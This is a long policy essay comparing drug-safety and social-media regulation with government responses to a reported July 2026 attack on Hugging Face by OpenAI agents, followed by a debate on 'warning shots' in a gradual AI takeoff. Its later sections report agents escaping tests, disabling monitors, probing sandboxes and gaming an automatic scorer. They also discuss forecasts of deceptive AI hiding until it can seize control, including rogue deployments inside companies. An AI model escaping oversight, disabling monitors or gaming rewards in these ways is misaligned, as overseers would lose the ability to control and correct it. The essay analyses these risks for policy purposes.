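The elixir's victims had taken the same red liquid and developed the same symptoms within weeks, so nobody could seriously dispute what had killed them. Instagram's role in a teenager's depression is harder to establish, because depression has many causes and a teenager who feels worse after using the app may also use it more when she feels bad. In Los Angeles, the defence questioned whether social media addiction exists and suggested that alleged abuse by Kaley's parents had caused her problems, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

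The harm from social media is also spread over a vast number of people. A doctor who lost six patients to the elixir knew that something was wrong, but seeing one or two more anxious teenagers a year gives a doctor no reason to suspect a particular product. Only statistics covering a whole population can show the change.

The platforms hold the best statistics because they know what each user saw and for how long, and they can experiment on millions of people. Court filings reported by Reuters in November 2025 describe a study that Meta began in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the study without publishing it. The plaintiffs say the company buried evidence of harm, while Meta says the method was flawed. Jurors in Los Angeles also saw documents that outsiders could not have obtained without a lawsuit. One document,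 quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

For years, Section 230 made such lawsuits difficult in the United States. The 1996 law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by suing over the design of the apps instead of their content, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This also moved the argument closer to a root cause, because an app's design determines how many children see harmful posts. The Raine family similarly argues that ChatGPT was defectively designed.

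Finally, people depend on social media in a way that nobody depended on the elixir. Patients who needed sulfanilamide could take the tablets instead, but a teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in 2023 by asking American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave. Many were using a product they wished did not exist, and only a rule covering everyone could have given them what they wanted.

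### Whether the evidence justified waiting

Legislators may also have been slow because the evidence of harm from social media was weak. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most of the studies behind such claims show only correlation, and that large reviews find small or mixed effects.

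Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than surveys can. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. But the experiment was short and did not test adolescents. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population.

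But a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose half of all teenagers use social media heavily, and one in 50 of these heavy users suffers a fall in well-being of two standard deviations, while nobody else is affected. The average gap between heavy and light users would be 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 standard deviations. Heavy use would then account for about 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent, of the variation in well-being, a tenth of Orben and Przybylski's ceiling. Yet among 20 million teenagers, 200,000 would be badly harmed. The calculation does not show that such a group exists. A survey of this kind could also miss a small group whom social media had rescued from isolation.

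A jury can therefore be right about Kaley while the National Academies are right about teenagers in general. Legislators' hesitation to ban children from something that might do most of them little harm also seems reasonable. But the uncertainty is a much weaker excuse for leaving the data with the companies. The 1938 law required sellers to produce evidence that a drug was safe, without anyone first having to prove it was dangerous. Legislators could likewise have demanded evidence from social media companies long before the scientific dispute was settled.

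### Whether there is a threshold of harm

The number of victims does not predict which failures changed the law. Congress acted after about 107 deaths from the elixir, and again when officials knew of three possible American victims of thalidomide. It did not act on years of deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol. It has not passed a law on the design of social media, although more than 1,500 people have sued over harm they attribute to it. A fixed threshold could explain the response to thalidomide only if it also counted victims in other countries.

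These cases cannot completely rule out a threshold of harm above which the law changes. Historians remember the elixir and thalidomide because the law changed afterwards, and a fair test would include the many drug accidents that nobody campaigned about. Some level of harm would probably force almost any government to respond. Below that level, other features of a failure seem to matter more than the amount of harm.

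The main difference between the elixir and dinitrophenol was how suddenly the harm appeared. Suddenness seems to affect how quickly a law passes more than whether it passes, since Britain and Australia eventually legislated on the gradual harms of social media. Identifiable victims also help laws pass. Molly Russell's father campaigned for the British law for years, and a coroner's finding about her death was easier to understand than a correlation across a population.

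A failure is also more likely to change the law if the public can tell who is to blame. Massengill made the poisonous elixir, and Richardson-Merrell distributed the thalidomide pills. Blame for a teenager's depression is harder to assign, and the Los Angeles jury had to divide it between two companies after two others had settled. Plaintiffs began to win once they focused on the companies' own design decisions instead of harmful posts by unknown users.

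Both drug laws also began as bills that reformers had drafted before the disaster. A draft is not enough, as the Kids Online Safety Act shows, but without one the opportunity may pass before anyone has agreed what to do. A draft is also the only one of these conditions that reformers can prepare in advance. Kefauver could not have foreseen thalidomide when he began asking about drug prices in 1959, but he had a bill for Congress to amend when the story broke.

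## Government action after the 2026 agent incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shared three features with the disasters that changed American drug law. It was sudden, everyone knew whose agents had done it, and a draft bill on advanced AI had been circulating in Congress since June. But nobody died, and the public had no victims to picture. The attack is therefore a test of whether a failure short of catastrophe can change policy. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, officials had opened many inquiries and obtained some promises, but the United States had no new federal law on AI safety.

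### Inquiries and bills from July to September

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

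The bill would not have covered most of the July attack. It applies only to systems offered to outside customers, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to misbehave). The attack began inside a test and came mostly from an unreleased research model. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had much of the text ready, which would explain why it fits the attack poorly. The bill was still in committee in late November.

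In August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI for information about the attack. California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue agents.

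The attack did not prompt all of this action. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026). Later that month, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed the company about its advertising, its handling of personal data and its models' sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. The attack did lead some states to seek further measures. Florida's attorney general has since sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

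Congress had less time to act than the states. By mid-September, the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that legislators had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

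### The White House Accord and the demand for reports

President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and help China catch up. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The Accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into computer systems, clearly in response to the summer's incidents.

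The Accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI signed up four outside assessors seven weeks after the Accord, but Altman had promised to admit outsiders before it existed, so the Accord may not have changed what OpenAI did.

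On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations on federal oversight are due in February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that by 16 October the force was telling AI companies to report incidents. The force then declared that reporting and repairing them was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the force did not say how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused.

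Clayton used a mild case to illustrate the need for reports. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

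In February, the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill failed. Eight months later, the administration was demanding reports itself, which is the clearest sign that federal policy changed. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the Utah bill also required safety plans and child protection plans, and the White House may have objected mainly to a state writing the rules.

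### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking financial penalties and a court order to change the company's practices.

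California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Bonta's office calling the July attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Losing control of an agent may not be the same thing as a cyber incident, and the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 80 resembled the attack on Hugging Face rather than something minor, such as a half-completed visa form.

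OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. The complaint has some merit, because the state's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other developers may respond by disclosing less. California counters that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. Both could be right, since OpenAI may have disclosed more to the public than its competitors did and still not have given the state everything it was entitled to know.

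California also had a binding agreement with OpenAI before the attack. Bonta signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and its security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico). This requirement evidently did not ensure that anyone stopped the test on 27 June.

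Four days after California sued, news emerged that Arizona had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI" agents (Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026)). The infiltration is only suspected, and the investigation does not mean that any company has been charged.

### State laws that were older than the attack

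The most important state laws on advanced AI were signed before the July 2026 incidents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

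SB 53 shows how a law written before an incident can fail to cover it. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into a company and hurts nobody does not count under that provision. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception provision might cover an agent that disables its monitors, but not if a test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

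In autumn 2026, Newsom signed two more AI safety bills and an order for research into a "kill switch", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's legislators must introduce their bills by February, so both bills probably predate the attack, although legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session. Illinois also enacted AI legislation in 2026, and it probably predates the attack too, because the state's regular session ends on 31 May, six weeks before the attack. The attack may have made either governor more willing to sign, but it is unlikely to have prompted the legislation.

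Federal legislation could now weaken some of these laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but no revised text had followed a week later. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the failed Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it. He opposes even a temporary bar on state rules because, he says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

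### Australia, the European Union and China

Australia is holding an inquiry into the breach of a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, and EU officials have requested information about the incidents. Existing EU law already allowed this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

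In September, around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, praised it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The channel's value depends on whether developers report incidents in their own countries.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Amodei published that essay on 30 November, and OpenAI's leaders published a proposal of their own within hours. Amodei wants a law with five elements:

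1. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

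The head of Anthropic would let states go further than the federal law and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports his argument that voluntary commitments are too weak, because a single company that abandons them can put the public at risk.

Anthropic has adopted parts of this. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will try a 14-day wait, though Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. He said no incident had caused the delay (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). A wait helps only if someone uses it to look for problems. Anthropic did not discover its January breach until August, months after a 90-day wait beginning in January would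 have ended.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can still monitor what their models do. This focus on monitoring fits OpenAI's experience, since its agents had been disabling monitors in October. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

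It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model divides a passage into *N* pieces and gave the *i*-th piece a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives each piece of a text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model that divides it into 100 pieces scores 10, while one that divides it into 150 scores 10^(100/150), or about 4.6, and looks far more capable. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from letting a model reason step by step. A legal limit based on perplexity would need a common text, a common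 way of counting, and someone other than the developer to run the test.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes "a chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic about its breaches, has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright. Amodei considers a ban or a pause infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. In early December, both companies' proposals were only days old, and neither was a bill.

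### Which responses reach the causes

| Response | Date | Type | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 2025 | Binding duties | Safety plans and reports of the gravest incidents |
| FTC, state and Australian investigations | From summer 2026 | Inquiries | What happened and who was responsible |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary promise | Monitoring, audits and board oversight |
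| Super Intelligence Force's demand | October | Statement, with no stated penalty | Reporting and repair after an incident |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Lawsuit that could produce a binding order | Safeguards at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | 30 November | Voluntary promise | Pace of development |
| Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals | 30 November | Statements | Pace, capability limits and outside checks |

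OpenAI's own evidence linked the attack to training rewards, impossible tasks and weak protection for internal tests. Amodei's first element would address the weak protection by requiring companies to assess the risks of internal training and use. The Accord partly addresses training. It calls for companies to monitor their models' alignment during training, but each company decides how to act on the results. A kill switch limits the damage once an agent has escaped. Incident reports could help prevent further incidents if someone studied them for common causes and shared the findings with other developers, as NASA does for airlines.

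### Fast by historical standards, but with the same incentives

Governments moved quickly compared with their responses to earlier failures. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The 1938 drug law came eight and a half months after the first reports about the elixir. That much time will not have passed since OpenAI's disclosure until early April 2027, so it is too soon to say that Congress has failed to act. NHTSA still had not made safety assessments compulsory for self-driving cars more than five years after the death in Tempe. Officials from both parties have made inquiries about the attack even though it killed nobody, and an administration hostile to regulation now insists on incident reports.

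Voters have also given Congress a reason to continue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, many voters may have been thinking of data centres' demand for electricity rather than rogue agents. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a law that Trump opposes would need the support of at least 11 Republican senators.

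The case against calling this a success is that developers' incentives have barely changed. Most of the binding state duties predate the attack, and the federal measures added since July carry no penalties. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports this as the company's reason for wanting common standards. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

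Liability could change those incentives without a new law. If California wins its case, every developer will have to weigh the cost of an escaped agent before starting a test, and the judgment could cover unreleased models that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. If the state loses, those incentives will depend largely on whether the Super Intelligence Force recommends penalties in February and whether Congress writes a bill that covers incidents during companies' own tests and training runs, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

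## Whether warning shots would help in a gradual takeoff

Many people who worry about AI expect a gradual takeoff to be safer than a sudden one, because it would give institutions failures to learn from. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautiously agrees that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well, without finding it safer in every respect. The hopeful argument makes five claims:

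1. A gradual takeoff produces moderate failures before catastrophic ones.
2. People notice these failures and attribute them to AI.
3. The failures have causes like those of later, worse ones.
4. Institutions repair those causes.
5. They finish the repairs in time.

A warning shot prevents a catastrophe only if all five steps hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three (0.8⁵). At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. These percentages are invented to illustrate how someone can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt that a warning shot would prevent a catastrophe.

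### Whether moderate failures come first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is a leading defender of the view that AI will advance gradually. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything in history. In this scenario, AI would already be changing the world, and presumably going wrong in visible ways, before anyone built a system that could overpower humanity. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

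Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks a capable AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until it can act decisively, because developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and training weeds out models that hold back. He expects that before an AI could design molecular machines, for example, people would have seen earlier ones do something slightly less impressive.

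Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that people would probably get no warning of deception in particular. He expected most advanced AI systems to be copies or adaptations of the same few models. If the original secretly had goals of its own, the others would share them, and they could all wait until they could act together and win. Rohin Shah replied that companies would adapt their models to different tasks, which would make the models behave differently. He also doubted that similar systems would wait, since people are very similar to one another and don't put off deceiving each other until they can take over the world. An AI might instead give a warning by tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money.

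Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the exchange, pointed out that warnings could be absent even if every ability improved smoothly. Sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may learn of the plan only when it succeeds. Similarly, an AI that could deceive people and judge its own chances before it could seize power would have no reason to try until it could succeed. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but still expected lesser warnings. He put the probability of deception that does minor damage at 95 percent, acts comparable to crimes at 90 percent, major destruction at 60 percent, and a failed takeover at 20 percent. These estimates assumed that progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do such damage.

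The 2026 incidents support Shah's view of lesser warnings. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by a non-profit that gives career advice, judges that the attack on Hugging Face would have been a serious felony if a person had done it. The agents partly fit Hubinger's prediction, since hundreds of them, most running on the same model, quickly began to cooperate, but they did not wait until they were sure of success. Reckless agents do seem to cause moderate failures first. The incidents provide little evidence about patient agents, which would not leave such signs.

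### Whether people recognise the warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster warns only people who are prepared to interpret it. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

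Elmore's own warning was a harmless event, her first sight of ChatGPT holding a conversation. She concluded from it that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and she left her job to campaign. She could draw that conclusion at once because she already had views on what it would mean if a machine learned language without built-in grammar. Gwern made a similar point about Bing's chatbot, whose threats looked like a warning to some people and a bug to others, depending on what they already believed.

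In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to more powerful AI published eight conditions that a warning must meet to produce an effective response. Some, such as suddenness and a ready-to-use proposal, also mattered for the drug laws. Others require that the event surprise people and turn them against further AI development. A pandemic started with AI's help would be sudden and horrifying, but proving that an AI had helped design the virus would be harder than settling the origin of Covid-19, which scientists still dispute. Governments might also respond by demanding better AI to develop treatments. The advocates conclude that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response.

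The attack on Hugging Face meets some of their conditions much better than others.

| Condition | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| It happens | Yes |
| It comes early enough to act on | Probably, but nobody knows by how much |
| People feel the harm | Barely, since it injured nobody |
| It is sudden | Yes, it lasted three days |
| It surprises people | Partly, since models were already known to cheat on tests |
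| People attribute it to AI | Yes |
| People turn against further AI development | Some did, while others wanted better defences |
| A policy response is ready | Partly, since Congress had a draft bill |

People can also learn too little from a failure even when they attribute it to AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated the attack as a warning to those who protect hospitals, utilities and banks from hackers. They should take it seriously, but better network security would not change what OpenAI's training rewarded. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people willing to acknowledge what the attack implied. In *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, Mowshowitz thought later revelations about the attack deserved banner headlines, but he mostly found brief reports.

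Earlier warnings had been no more effective, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages but had little lasting effect.

Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* disputes the idea that people need a single unmistakable alarm. It argues that concern usually builds as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. The months after the attack fit this description fairly well. 80,000 Hours reports that a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI development. In September, a YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human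 race. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how many of them the attack persuaded.

### Whether small failures have the same causes as large ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that left people able to respond would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick, and treat the disaster as a reason to build one.

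Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on their first attempt with a truly dangerous system, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. They can reproduce failures on a small scale, experiment on weaker models, and find out which remedies work. He worries that nothing forces them to do so. A company can sell a valuable product without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, so commercial failure will not show in time that the problem is unsolved.

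The history of reward hacking supports Christiano. The agent that circled for points in a boat-racing game in 2016 was far less capable than the agents of July 2026, but both had learned from rewards that did not match what their designers wanted, so the early lesson still applied ten years later.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the resemblance will end when it matters most. The agents in July tried to fool an automatic scorer. A repair that works on them may not work on agents that try to fool the people checking the repair, and developers can't easily test this on models that don't try to deceive them. Developers can build artificial examples, as Christiano suggests, but they would have to guess how a more capable model would behave.

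### Whether institutions repair the cause

In early 2021, Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI (*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares, 2022). One test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be easy because a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people, public money paid for much of the research, and hardly anyone profited from it. If governments would not restrict it even then, he thought they were unlikely to restrict AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it. By 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". The pandemic also discouraged Christiano, who in 2019 had given humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge.

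Readers of Soares's essay objected that he relied on a single example. Governments had prepared for the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, before it could do much damage. They had also helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and set up a system to track asteroids. One reader who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic found the government easy to influence. Another said campaigners usually allow six to ten years for a major reform. A defender of Soares answered that AI was a harder problem than any of these.

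Covid-19 is also an imperfect test because scientists disagree about whether laboratory research, which Soares was asking governments to fix, contributed to the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a remote chance should have been enough for governments to act. That is reasonable advice, but Covid-19 would be stronger evidence about how governments will respond to AI if they had ignored a cause that nobody disputed. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack provides a better test because it documents how training had rewarded agents for breaking limits.

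A more hopeful argument from 2026 is that politicians may not need a catastrophe to regulate AI. They could wait for a disaster before regulating other dangers because their own lives were seldom at risk, but a single AI incident could kill everyone. Once they understood this, the argument goes, they would treat AI like a possible war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament and never agreed on the details.

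Companies may also not know how to fix the cause of a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares write that after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable fault, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven Apollo missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Models develop through training rather than being assembled from parts that engineers understand, so nobody can trace the misbehaviour to a specific fault.

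They wrote this in August 2025, and it now seems somewhat too harsh. Anthropic's inquiry into its 2026 breaches was a serious attempt at failure analysis, although it did not find a single root cause in training. Technical understanding also does not guarantee a repair. Nineteen years after Apollo 1, NASA lost Challenger because of a joint that its engineers had repeatedly warned about.

### Whether the repairs come in time

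One common measure of an AI model's capability is the length of task it can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. After *t* months it will have grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4)

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, an 18-month investigation would end 4.5 doublings after the failure, when models could complete tasks about 23 times as long. If the model that failed could do eight hours of work, its successors could do about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the death in Tempe, which would be enough time for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

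METR and Redwood published their review of the Hugging Face attack 44 days after it ended. In six weeks, about a third of the assumed doubling time, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.3, from eight hours to just over ten, so the review described models much like the ones developers were still using. The assumed pace matters a great deal for the longer investigation. If task length doubled every seven months instead, it would grow by a factor of about six over that investigation's 18 months.

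The calculation shows how far models may have advanced by the time a report appears, but not whether the report's lessons still apply. Task length measures what a model can do, not what it tries to do or why. If investigators found that training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, the finding would be just as relevant to a model that can work for a month. It might be more relevant, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. A finding that agents cannot get past a particular barrier could become outdated much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute made the mistake of continuing to rely on an old judgment about internet access.

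A slow investigation can therefore still be worthwhile if it finds a cause in training or management and developers contain the danger in the meantime. The six-week review was fast partly because it left out what OpenAI's staff had decided. It would make sense to run a quick review to guide containment and a longer one to find the cause.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers, thinks institutions may have little time either to learn from moderate AI failures or to come to accept them. On 28 August 2026, two days after the review came out, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The known cases of reward hacking from six months earlier had typically involved single agents that edited a test or found an answer file. She wrote that, compared with those cases, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

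Cotra expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running secretly inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents might gain control of the company, and governments and armed forces might depend on its systems by then.

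Her halfway mark is only an impression, and her six-month forecast is about what agents will be able to do, not when they will take over. Her point about visibility is stronger. The agents in July left plenty of evidence because they were trying to fool a scorer rather than people. Agents that hid from people could do something worse and attract less attention, especially if a company also played down the incident.

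More incidents came to light in September and October, so the attack was not literally the last warning, but none was as dramatic. In two of them, agents disabled or removed monitoring, perhaps for innocent reasons. A rogue deployment would also need to do this. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, the month the Super Intelligence Force is due to make its recommendations. An 18-month investigation of the attack would not finish until January 2028.

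### Habituation and practice

A gradual takeoff gives institutions more than one opportunity to learn. If each of ten failures independently had a 10 percent chance of leading to a real repair, the chance of at least one repair would be 65 percent. But the outcomes are not independent when the same institutions respond each time, and people may take each new failure less seriously than the last.

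Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way this happens in *The Lemoine Effect*. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the danger becomes more serious, people still remember the alarm as foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 models had done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention.

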